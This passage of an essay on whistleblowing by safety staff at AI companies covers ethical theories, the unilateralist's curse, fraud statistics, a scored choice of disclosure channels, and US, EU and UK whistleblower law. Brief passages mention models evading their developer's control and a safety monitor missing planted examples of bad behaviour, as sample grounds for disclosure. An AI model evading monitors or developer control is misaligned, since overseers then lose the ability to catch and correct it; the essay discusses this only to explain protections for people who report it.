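In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Michael Davis argued that so many real cases contradict the standard theory, of which De George's test is a version, that they seem to overwhelm it. Whistleblowers often suffer greatly for speaking out, which is a lot to ask of someone whose only link to the harm is that they could prevent it. Some reveal wrongs that have harmed nobody, or harm that has already happened, and many fail to prevent anything.

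The example philosophers argue over most is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Chapman University's *The Whistle Blowers* (2013) recounts how he warned his bosses and NASA officials that rubber seals in the boosters could fail if the air was too cold at launch. In January 1986 NASA launched the shuttle Challenger in near-freezing weather, and seven astronauts died. Boisjoly then testified about the launch decision to a presidential commission. His testimony could not save the crew, so the standard theory, which justifies whistleblowing by the harm it prevents, does not easily explain why he should have given it. Defenders of the theory reply that a false official record would itself have been harmful.

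Davis based the duty on the whistleblower's own part in the wrong. On his account, employees must reveal what they know to the public, or to someone who can act for it, when:

- the information comes from their work for an organisation;
- they belong to it voluntarily;
- they believe that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
- they believe that their own work will contribute to the wrong unless they speak;
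- they have good grounds for both beliefs; and
- both beliefs are true.

Employees can justify going outside the company without showing that speaking out will work. This standard fits a safety lead's position in one respect, because executives often rely on the lead's evaluation when they say that a model is ready. If the company misstates the results in public, the lead has contributed to a deception even if the model turns out to be harmless. Resigning may not end the lead's complicity, since the company can go on using the evaluation.

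Davis's account is less helpful when nobody has lied. Decent people may disagree about whether to release a model after honest tests show some risk. If it is wrong to expose the public to even a small chance of catastrophe without its agreement, as one could argue, then every frontier developer may be doing wrong, and the safety lead should perhaps have spoken years ago. Employees also can't use the requirement that their beliefs be true to decide in advance whether to disclose. Because Davis leaves out consequences, his conditions could oblige an employee to make a disclosure that stops nothing and teaches competitors a dangerous technique.

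Davis is probably the better guide for a safety lead whose company is giving a false account of the lead's own work. When the lead's complaint is that the company is moving too fast, but is honest about what it is doing, De George's questions about harm, evidence and the chance of success are more useful, even if the answers are uncertain.

### Staying or leaving

A safety lead can also resign. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) called leaving an unsatisfactory organisation "exit" and trying to improve it from within "voice". Loyalty inclines people to stay and use their voice. Hirschman warned that exit can fatally weaken voice when an organisation's most valuable members leave. His examples include public schools, where the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, leaving fewer people to complain.

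The people in charge may be glad to see their critics leave. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to offer limited opportunities for exit to people "whose voice might be uncomfortable". People at an AI company may similarly find it easier to agree on a release date after its most worried researchers leave.

There are therefore serious reasons to stay. By staying, a safety lead can still comment on the next test plan and perhaps win a delay that nobody outside hears about. The lead also keeps access to the evidence. Frances Haugen, for example, gathered her documents while she still worked at Facebook. If the lead leaves, the company will fill the vacancy, possibly with someone who asks fewer questions. If the most cautious people leave every developer, less cautious people will test the most powerful models.

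The case against staying is that its benefits are easy to imagine and hard to check. Jan Leike led a team at OpenAI and still could not get the computing power the company had promised it. Access to evidence is worth little to someone who never uses it. The argument that a replacement would be less careful could justify staying in almost any job, and it ignores the credibility that a respected safety lead lends to a release. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* notes that people who leave are no longer complicit in what the group does, and that their leaving can signal dissatisfaction.

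Staff also have a reason to distrust their own preference for staying. Hirschman, writing about immigrants to the United States, suggested that people who sacrificed a lot to get into a place are slower to admit their doubts about it. Researchers who have turned down other careers and are waiting for equity to vest may be similarly slow. One safeguard is to write down in advance, without confidential details, what would make staying pointless, such as a second launch with less monitoring than agreed, and to give the note to a friend who will ask about it.

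The political theorist Brian Barry objected that Hirschman had treated two decisions as one: whether to leave and whether to speak up. A person can do either, both or neither. Staying and keeping quiet does the least to change the company. A threat to leave can strengthen a demand, as it did when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft. That threat worked because the company could not have replaced them all, so a single safety lead, who can be replaced, has less leverage.

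### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful employee may be wrong to disclose, and a mistaken disclosure becomes more likely as more people are in a position to make one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a case where each of several well-meaning people can take an important step alone. If the step is a bad idea, only one of them has to overrate it for it to happen.

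Suppose 20 insiders know about a shortened test, and disclosing it would do more harm than good. If each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging disclosure warranted, the chance of at least one mistaken disclosure is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 50 insiders, it is about 92%. In general, if each of N people has an independent chance p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

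These figures assume people make mistakes independently. Colleagues at one company read the same test results and talk to one another, so they are more likely to be wrong together. If all 20 always made the same judgment, the chance of a mistaken disclosure would be only 5%. The figure for a real team is probably in between.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts, and each can allow for the possibility of being the most alarmed person in the group. In one version of their model, four people estimate the value of a step, and their errors vary as much as the value itself. Each should act only if the step looks better than neutral by a full standard deviation. Few people could do this calculation for a real disclosure, as Bostrom and his co-authors more or less admit. A simpler rule is to act only if most of the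 people able to take the step would agree with it.

A safety lead can start with colleagues who already have access to the information, ideally including one who thinks the release is safe. The company's lawyers represent the company, but an outside lawyer can help the lead separate what they saw from what they inferred, and must normally keep the conversation confidential. Talking to a colleague or an outside lawyer leaves the decision open, whereas nobody can take back a published document, and the unilateralist's curse is more serious for irreversible steps.

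Waiting for agreement can also prevent warranted disclosures. Suppose instead that disclosure is warranted, but each of the 20 insiders has only a 10% chance of both recognizing this and being willing to act. The table compares three rules, again assuming that people decide independently.

| Insiders who must agree before anyone discloses | Chance of disclosure when it is a mistake (5% each) | Chance of disclosure when it is warranted (10% each) |
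|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 88% |
| 2 | 26% | 61% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% |

With these invented inputs, requiring a third person's agreement prevents most of the mistakes but also most of the disclosures that should have happened. In practice it could prevent even more of those disclosures, because willing colleagues may take weeks to find one another, and each conversation gives managers another chance to find out.

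History also gives some reason to doubt that people should defer to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, and most of the officials with access to it would presumably have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own principle and suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders. That seems right for an AI company too, because its staff own equity whose value may depend on the release, and the public would bear much of the risk. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has usually been beneficial, though the record may look good partly because people remember cases like Ellsberg's and forget the failures.

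The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a group to act too often when any one member can act alone. Where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may bring the number of disclosures closer to the right level. This is probably true of AI company staff, who risk losing their jobs and a lot of money. The curse justifies consulting one or two well-informed people, but not waiting until most of the team agrees.

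### Evidence from other industries

Much of the statistical evidence on whistleblowers concerns corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, searching about 800 news articles for each case to find out who first exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, industry regulators and the media in 13% each, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, in 7%. The employees' share may be too low, because a journalist's secret source would not show up in the articles.

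Money affected whether employees exposed fraud. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim 15% to 30% of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly. These are the employees' own allegations, but they suggest that a safety lead who speaks openly should expect some reprisal.

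Dyck and colleagues looked only at frauds that had come to light, so their figures show who exposed them but not how many employees tried and failed. Employees' advantage of seeing problems in their normal work probably carries over to AI, and may be larger there because so few outsiders see unreleased models. The financial reward mostly does not carry over, since a company that lawfully hastens a release pays no penalty that a whistleblower could share. Exposing a fraud is useful even years later, whereas a safety lead may have only two weeks to act.

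There is also some evidence that companies benefit from internal reports. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. Stubben and Welch's summary of an earlier version, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), reported that an increase of one standard deviation in the use of a reporting system was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less in settlements the following year. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%.

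This does not prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Companies that used their systems heavily were also more profitable, and weakly governed companies used theirs less, so good management might explain both the reports and the lack of lawsuits. Stubben and Welch have a fair reply to the separate objection that the number of reports simply reflects the number of problems. If it did, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits. Still, many of the reports concerned matters such as harassment, theft and workplace safety, on which a company can often act without delaying its main product. Managers who handle those complaints well may resist one about a release date. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of dangers that are still lawful.

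Boisjoly's position is closer to a safety lead's. Before the launch, he warned the right people, including officials at NASA, which was the customer and could have stopped the launch, but they went ahead. The auditor Cynthia Cooper had more success at the telecom company WorldCom in 2002, where she and several of her staff uncovered a $3.8 billion accounting fraud. One likely reason is that other people could recheck the accounts she relied on, while Boisjoly's warning was a forecast. Safety leads usually have forecasts too, which is another reason to base a complaint on something others can verify, such as a skipped test.

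Nobody can know whether a call to a newspaper the night before the launch would have saved Challenger. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. NASA could have waited for warmer weather without worrying that a competitor would launch first. Challenger also broke apart in public view, which led to an inquiry, whereas an AI model could do damage that nobody notices for months. *Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger Disaster* (Russell Boisjoly, Curtis and Mellican, 1989), a case study, describes Roger Boisjoly's efforts to set the record straight despite the negative consequences for him.

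### A worked decision

Suppose a company will launch a model in 14 days. It has cut a safety test from six weeks to one, and the head of research has refused in writing to restore the full six weeks. The safety lead has checked the facts with a colleague and a lawyer, and wants to choose one recipient for a report. The board's safety committee meets in nine days.

Every number in this example is invented. The safety lead values a successful delay at 100 points and counts a reprisal, such as losing the job and some equity, as a loss of 30 points. Each channel's score is the chance of a delay times 100, minus the chance of a reprisal times 30.

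| Channel | Chance of delaying the launch | Chance of reprisal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's safety committee | 20% | 10% | 20 − 3 = 17 |
| Press, anonymously | 15% | 40% | 15 − 12 = 3 |
| Regulator, in confidence | 3% | 5% | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Member of Congress | 5% | 15% | 5 − 4.5 = 0.5 |
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The committee scores highest by a wide margin, and the number of points deducted for a reprisal hardly affects that result. With no deduction, the committee would still lead the press by 20 to 15. With a deduction of 90 points, the committee would score 11 and every other channel would fall below zero.

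The top-scoring option depends on the committee's chance of acting before the launch. If its next meeting is three weeks away, that chance might drop from 20% to 1%, which would lower the committee's score to −2 and leave the press first with 3 points. So before choosing, the safety lead should find out when the committee meets and whether its chair can call an emergency session.

If the employee can't reach the committee, the best channel depends on the other inputs. If a reprisal meant a loss of 40 points instead of 30, as it might for an employee whose visa depends on the job, the press would score −1 and the regulator would come out ahead with 1. Legal protection could reduce the loss, but retaliation claims are slow and often fail. Someone who thinks the launch risks a catastrophe might value a delay at 1,000 points. The press would then score 138, far more than any other channel, even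 after allowing for the reprisal.

The scores don't account for the chance that the safety lead is wrong. If the lead puts that chance at one in five and thinks a mistaken news story would do 20 points of damage, the score for going to the press drops by another 4 points. With the committee out of reach, that would put going to the press below both going to the regulator and telling nobody.

The order also matters, because a safety lead who fails with the committee can still approach a reporter. But the directors would then know who had complained, and would suspect the safety lead if a story appeared in the following days. If this raised the chance of a reprisal from 40% to 70%, the score for the press would fall from 3 to −6. A safety lead who may need the press later should therefore consider reporting to the committee anonymously, if the company allows it, though directors may find it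 harder to question an anonymous source.

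## Which disclosures the law protects

No single American statute determines whether an AI company can lawfully punish a safety lead for reporting a concern. Congress and the states have passed whistleblower laws one industry or one scandal at a time, and each law has its own conditions. A disclosure is protected if it meets every condition of at least one of these laws, in which case it is unlawful to punish the person for making it.

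### Four questions to ask of any disclosure

The conditions vary, but nearly all of them concern the same four things:

1. Who is speaking? Employees almost always qualify. Contractors, former employees and outside evaluators may not.
2. What is the disclosure about? Most laws cover breaches of law, sometimes only of particular laws. A few also cover dangers that break no law.
3. Who receives it? Managers and regulators usually count, legislators sometimes do, and in the United States reporters hardly ever do.
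4. What does the speaker believe, and on what grounds? Most laws require a reasonable belief, meaning one that someone with the same knowledge and training could hold. Some require only good faith, meaning an honest belief.

A disclosure has to pass all four tests under the same law. A contractor who warns a senator about a danger that breaks no law isn't protected just because one statute covers contractors and another covers disclosures to senators. None of the laws below requires the speaker to be right, although documents make it easier to show that a mistaken belief was reasonable.

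The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about monitoring would meet most laws' requirements for who makes a disclosure and who receives it, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that their belief was reasonable. The subject of their disclosure is less likely to qualify, because few laws required OpenAI to monitor its models during tests. Whether the company could lawfully have punished them would depend on where they worked and what it had promised in public.

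### California

Most American frontier developers have their main offices in California, where two laws matter. The general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code*, it protects reports to a government or law enforcement agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to correct the problem, as well as testimony to a public body holding an inquiry. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a breach of a statute or regulation. A report is protected even if making it is part of the employee's job, as it often is for a safety lead. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that section 1102.5 does not cover contractors or dangers that break no rule.

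The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, indirectly widened the general law by turning some safety promises into legal duties. Its strictest rules apply to large frontier developers, defined as companies that have used or plan to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance or about catastrophic risk, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A company that violates these duties breaks state law, so any employee can report the violation under section 1102.5.

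If a framework promises a six-week test and the company runs a one-week test, a safety lead can report a violation. But the company can change the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company has no duty under SB 53 to keep a promise made elsewhere, such as OpenAI's promise of computing power to Jan Leike's team, unless its framework repeats the promise.

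SB 53 separately protects reports of certain dangers, whether or not anyone has broken the law. This protection is only for a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, and perhaps everyone in information security too, but a court could read the definition more narrowly. If a safety lead and an engineer on a product team come across the same test result, the safety lead should qualify but the engineer may not.

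The danger must be specific and substantial, and must result from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
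- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, without meaningful human oversight; or
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The threshold has some odd results. A model certain to kill 40 people would fall below it, but a model with a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people might qualify if a court considered a 1% risk material, even though its expected toll is lower, at 10 deaths.

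This protection would probably not cover reports about Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company either. Its model could plan crippling cyberattacks, but they put the damage in the tens of millions of dollars, and a person would be directing the attacks. However, the company also publicly misrepresented its test results. If those statements concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with its framework, any employee could now report them as a violation. Bullock and Arnold wrote before California passed SB 53, which improved protection for large developers' California staff.

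Covered employees can report a danger to the state attorney general, a "federal authority", a superior, or another covered employee with authority to deal with it. LawAI warns that members of Congress may not count as a federal authority. The general law is similarly unclear, because a single member's office is not obviously a government agency. Testimony at a committee hearing, however, would fit that law's wording on public inquiries.

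Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused. This would have helped with the problem described earlier of warnings never reaching the board. However, an employee who needs only good faith to use the channel must also have reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI observes that someone with an honest but weakly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them. Nothing in SB 53 explicitly forbids the company from trying to identify who made a report.

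The rules of evidence favor employees who sue. They must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding. The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53's transparency rules, so the employee's own lawsuit is the greater deterrent for a large developer.

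It is not always clear which companies these rules cover. Using public information, LawAI could identify only one large frontier developer in January 2026, OpenAI. But Anthropic had published a compliance framework under the law by then, and developers have since trained larger models, so there are probably others.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, comes closer to what a safety lead needs. Since January 2022 it has covered employees, former employees and many individual contractors who reasonably believe that a practice breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. It protects disclosures to supervisors and to public bodies, which the statute defines to include Congress and its individual members.

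Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before they go to a public body. They can skip this step if, for example, they reasonably fear an imminent and serious danger or the destruction of evidence. A safety lead who already has a signed refusal from an executive has met the notice requirement. Successful claimants can get their jobs back, lost pay and, if the employer acted maliciously, punitive damages.

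The main limitation is geographical. Frontier developers have staff in New York but do much of their research in and around San Francisco, and a Californian employee can't simply choose New York law. Once New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, New York staff should also be able to report breaches of its safety duties as violations of law.

Illinois has offered similar protection since an amendment took effect in January 2025. It covers employees who tell a supervisor, a company officer or a government agency about a practice they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. It is less clear whether the amendment covers a private conversation with a member of Congress. Few people train frontier models in Illinois, so the law matters mainly as a precedent for other states.

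### Federal law on misleading investors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, or another federal offence involving fraud on shareholders. They can report to a supervisor, a federal agency, or any member or committee of Congress. For staff at a listed AI developer, this is the clearest federal protection for disclosures to Congress, but it covers only these types of fraud and breaches of SEC rules.

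The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added stronger remedies for people who report securities violations to the SEC. They can sue without first complaining to the Labor Department, and can recover double their lost pay. If the SEC collects more than $1 million in penalties because of their information, they can also receive 10% to 30% of the money. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people.

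Dodd-Frank does not protect someone who tells only Congress. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the law's protection from retaliation requires a report to the SEC. A safety lead who told a senator about a misleading prospectus could rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, but could claim under Dodd-Frank only if they had also told the SEC in writing before any retaliation.

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 prohibits impeding anyone from telling the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblowers relied on the rule in a 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) notes that the SEC need not show that a contract actually silenced anyone. The rule covers only communications with the SEC, so it does not help someone whose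 contract forbids them to speak to Congress.

Dodd-Frank and Rule 21F-17 can apply to private companies, because they too can defraud investors. Anthropic's staff could therefore use both before the company went public. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Going public brought the company under Sarbanes-Oxley, which protects employees who report investor fraud to managers or to Congress. It also gave employees many more statements to check, since a listed company must regularly describe its business and risks to investors.

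Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after Anthropic's listing to sell, although non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Many employees who report something in the first months will therefore still own most of their shares, and a report that lowers the share price would cost them money even without retaliation.

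OpenAI's staff generally lack Sarbanes-Oxley protection because the company is not publicly listed. It does not plan to list before 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta staff have this protection through their listed parent companies. xAI's staff should too, because its parent, SpaceX, listed in June 2026.

Even at a listed company, a protected disclosure must concern fraud or a breach of securities rules. If Anthropic tells investors that it is training a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a safety lead who reports the weak safeguards has probably not reported a fraud. If the company claims to monitor every model but does not, a lead who reports this has a much better case, provided the claim would matter to a reasonable investor.

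Early results under Sarbanes-Oxley were also discouraging. Officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Gitau and colleagues report that two of the law's drafters, Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, objected to this reading. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. This history is a reason to check which company signs an AI employee's contract, and to be cautious about any new statute with untested wording.

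### Federal contracts and trade secrets

A less familiar federal law may better protect someone worried about a danger that breaks no law. Title 41, section 4712 of the US Code protects employees of federal contractors and grant recipients who report certain subjects, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager, among others. A similar statute covers Defense Department contractors.

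It is uncertain how far these laws would help an AI researcher. Courts may expect a connection between the danger and the federal work, and the laws may not cover some government deals. OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon agreement of June 2025, for example, was an "other transaction", a flexible arrangement rather than a standard procurement contract. Still, a safety lead at a company with federal customers should ask a lawyer about section 4712, because it is one of the few federal laws that protect disclosures to Congress about dangers that break no law.

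Laws against retaliation don't necessarily stop a company from suing over the disclosure of its information. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from federal and state trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. The immunity presumably covers disclosures to members of Congress, who are federal officials. It doesn't excuse breaking into a computer system to get the evidence.

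Because the immunity depends on a suspected "violation of law," it is least useful for reporting dangers that nobody has made illegal, which may be when safety leads need it most. If a safety lead gives a senator's office an unreleased model's architecture to explain such a danger, the lead cannot easily claim to be reporting a suspected violation, so the company might sue. California's general whistleblower law does not cover revealing trade secrets, according to the legal website LegalFina. A disclosure that describes a failed test and leaves out the architecture is safer under both laws.

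### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law gives broader protection. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the directive covers it. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

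The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and secure those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Cutting a test short may break no law in the United States, but in the EU it may be evidence that the company has failed in its duty to assess the risk. An employee in the EU can therefore sometimes report inadequate safeguards as a breach of the law, without needing a special rule that protects reports of lawful dangers.

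People can report within the company or go directly to an authority. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask the sender questions without learning who they are. The directive also protects public disclosures in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent or manifest danger.

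The tool can receive reports from anywhere, but protection from retaliation comes from the national laws of EU countries. An employee in Dublin or Paris is well placed to use those laws, while one in San Francisco with a Californian contract might have no European remedy if they lost their job over the same report.

In the United Kingdom, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers employees and many other workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest. The information must tend to show wrongdoing or danger of a kind the Act lists, such as a breach of a legal obligation or a likely danger to someone's health or safety. The conditions are least strict for disclosures to the employer, somewhat stricter for those to certain regulators or a member of Parliament, and much stricter for those to the press. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of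 its researchers have a legal protection that most of their colleagues in California lack when they report dangers that break no law.

### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792, would create a federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and H.R. 3460 is the House version. The Act was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), so nobody can rely on it yet.

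The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold for computing power or revenue. It protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a company's "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

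Staff could report to a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act, a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. A safety lead could therefore tell a senator about a danger that breaks no law, a disclosure that neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor California law clearly protects.

An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, and the employee had not caused the delay in bad faith, the employee could sue in federal court and request a jury trial. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration first. The bill offers no reward for reporting.

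The bill allows an employee up to six years to go to court, but only after complaining to the Labor Department. The deadline for that complaint may be only 90 days, because the bill borrows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that normally sets that limit. An employee who relies on the six-year limit and complains too late could lose the claim.

Supporters of the bill have published a long list of its gaps. Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could argue that almost any response was adequate. The words have some merit because they encourage people to let the company fix a problem before reporting it, but a safety lead can seldom see everything the company has done in response. It would be simpler to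 protect reports of a substantial and specific danger, as the law for federal employees already does, and let the officials who receive them ask about the company's response.

Another gap is that the bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law. A developer's breach of its own SB 53 framework would therefore not be covered unless it also amounted to a failure to respond to a danger. An employee could still rely on California law, but it may not protect a report to Congress. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws and reports made to state officials.

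Outside evaluators are harder to protect. A researcher at a testing organisation is usually employed by that organisation rather than by the developer. The bill might stop the testing organisation from dismissing the researcher for reporting a danger at the developer, since it does not require the danger to be at the researcher's own employer. It would not clearly stop the developer from cutting off the researcher's access or pressing the organisation to assign someone else. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

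The bill does not specify whether double lost pay includes equity, and courts have disagreed about how to treat unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues want the bill's text to include it. They cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If half is equity and a dismissed engineer goes a year without work, double lost pay would be about $1.1 million with equity included, but only $557,000 if a court counted salary alone.

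They also want to add:

- court orders that stop retaliation while a case is pending;
- a presumption of retaliation if the company punishes someone within 90 days of a report;
- protection for people whose visas depend on their jobs;
- fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue; and
- a ban on contracts that discourage reports, modelled on Rule 21F-17.

The court orders may matter most to a safety lead trying to stop an imminent release, because they could keep that person in the job while the evidence is still useful. Fines might deter a company from retaliating, but they would do little for an employee who needs an income during a long case.

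### Objections to broader protection

Companies and security officials have reasons to resist some of these additions. The concern about trade secrets is a strong argument against protecting disclosures to the press or activists, but a weaker one against protecting confidential reports to officials, who can receive the information without giving it to competitors.

A report about a dangerous model may itself contain dangerous information. An employee who reports that a model helps people make a pathogen might have to include the instructions it gave. Sending that material to several congressional offices would create more places where someone could steal it. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting employees' reports from California's public records law and requiring officials to weigh security risks before they pass a report on. S. 1792 has no comparable rules for handling the disclosures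 it protects, but Congress could add some without narrowing the protection.

Mistaken reports are also inevitable if the law protects reasonable beliefs. As the unilateralist's curse suggests, the more people the law protects, the more likely it is that someone will make a mistaken disclosure. Protecting only safety staff might reduce errors, and LawAI lists better-informed reports as an advantage of SB 53's narrow definition. But that restriction also deters other engineers who happen to see the evidence from reporting it. Restricting who can receive protected reports seems the better safeguard, because a regulator can check a report before acting on it, whereas readers of a news story cannot.

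An employee's managers and regulators may still do nothing while a release approaches. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or are futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. The EU's directive has comparable conditions. Such a rule could be justified for narrow emergencies, but an employee would have to guess how a court would later judge the emergency.

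The objection that whistleblower laws slow development is less convincing. Bullock and Arnold point out that a law like S. 1792 requires no tests, licences or paperwork, and that a company can comply by not retaliating. Even some prominent critics of AI regulation reacted favorably to California's bill.

### Three sample disclosures

Suppose that a safety lead works for a listed company that meets SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer. The lead has a reasonable belief in each of the following statements and reports it in confidence to a suitable official:

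- Missed commitment: "Our published framework requires a six-week biological weapons test. We ran it for one week."
- Misleading investors: "We told investors that we monitor all our agents. Last week we monitored 62% of their runs."
- Forecast: "I think that our next model will be uncontrollable."

Each row of the table assumes that the lead works where that law applies. The last column shows whether the law would also protect a disclosure to a single member of Congress.

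| Law | Missed commitment | Misleading investors | Forecast | One member of Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (general law and SB 53) | Yes; breaking the framework breaks state law | Yes, as a suspected breach of federal law | Only for covered employees, with grounds for a specific catastrophic danger | Unclear |
| New York | Likely, if the short test creates a substantial and specific danger | Yes | Possibly, with specific evidence | Yes, normally after trying to notify the employer |
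| Illinois | Likely, on the same ground | Yes | Possibly, with specific evidence | Unclear |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if the company misled investors about it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if the company misled investors about it | Yes, if the SEC receives it in writing | No | Not without a report to the SEC |
| EU directive | Yes, if it also breaches the AI Act | Only if EU financial law applies | Only if it points to a breach, such as failing to assess the risk | No |
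| United Kingdom | Likely, if it breaches a legal duty or endangers people | Likely | Possibly, if harm is likely | No, though a British MP can qualify |
| S. 1792 (not in force) | If the company failed to respond appropriately to a danger | Probably, as a breach of federal law connected with AI | Probably not, if highly speculative | Yes |

Disclosing the missed commitment is best protected in California because the company put the six-week test in its framework. If the company had made the promise only in a blog post, the lead would have to show a danger or a misleading statement. The investor disclosure is well protected almost everywhere in the United States, but a lawyer would still ask whether the company claimed to monitor every run and whether investors would have cared.

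The forecast has a weak claim to protection because it doesn't identify anything the company has done. The lead might have better grounds if they reported the evidence behind it: "The monitor missed 20 of the 50 examples of bad behavior that we planted. The head of research has seen the result and still plans to start training on Monday." A covered employee in California could argue that this shows a specific danger of a model evading control. In New York, the lead could give the same two sentences to a member of Congress, having already raised the result with the head of research.

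## Confidentiality agreements, dismissal and other reprisals

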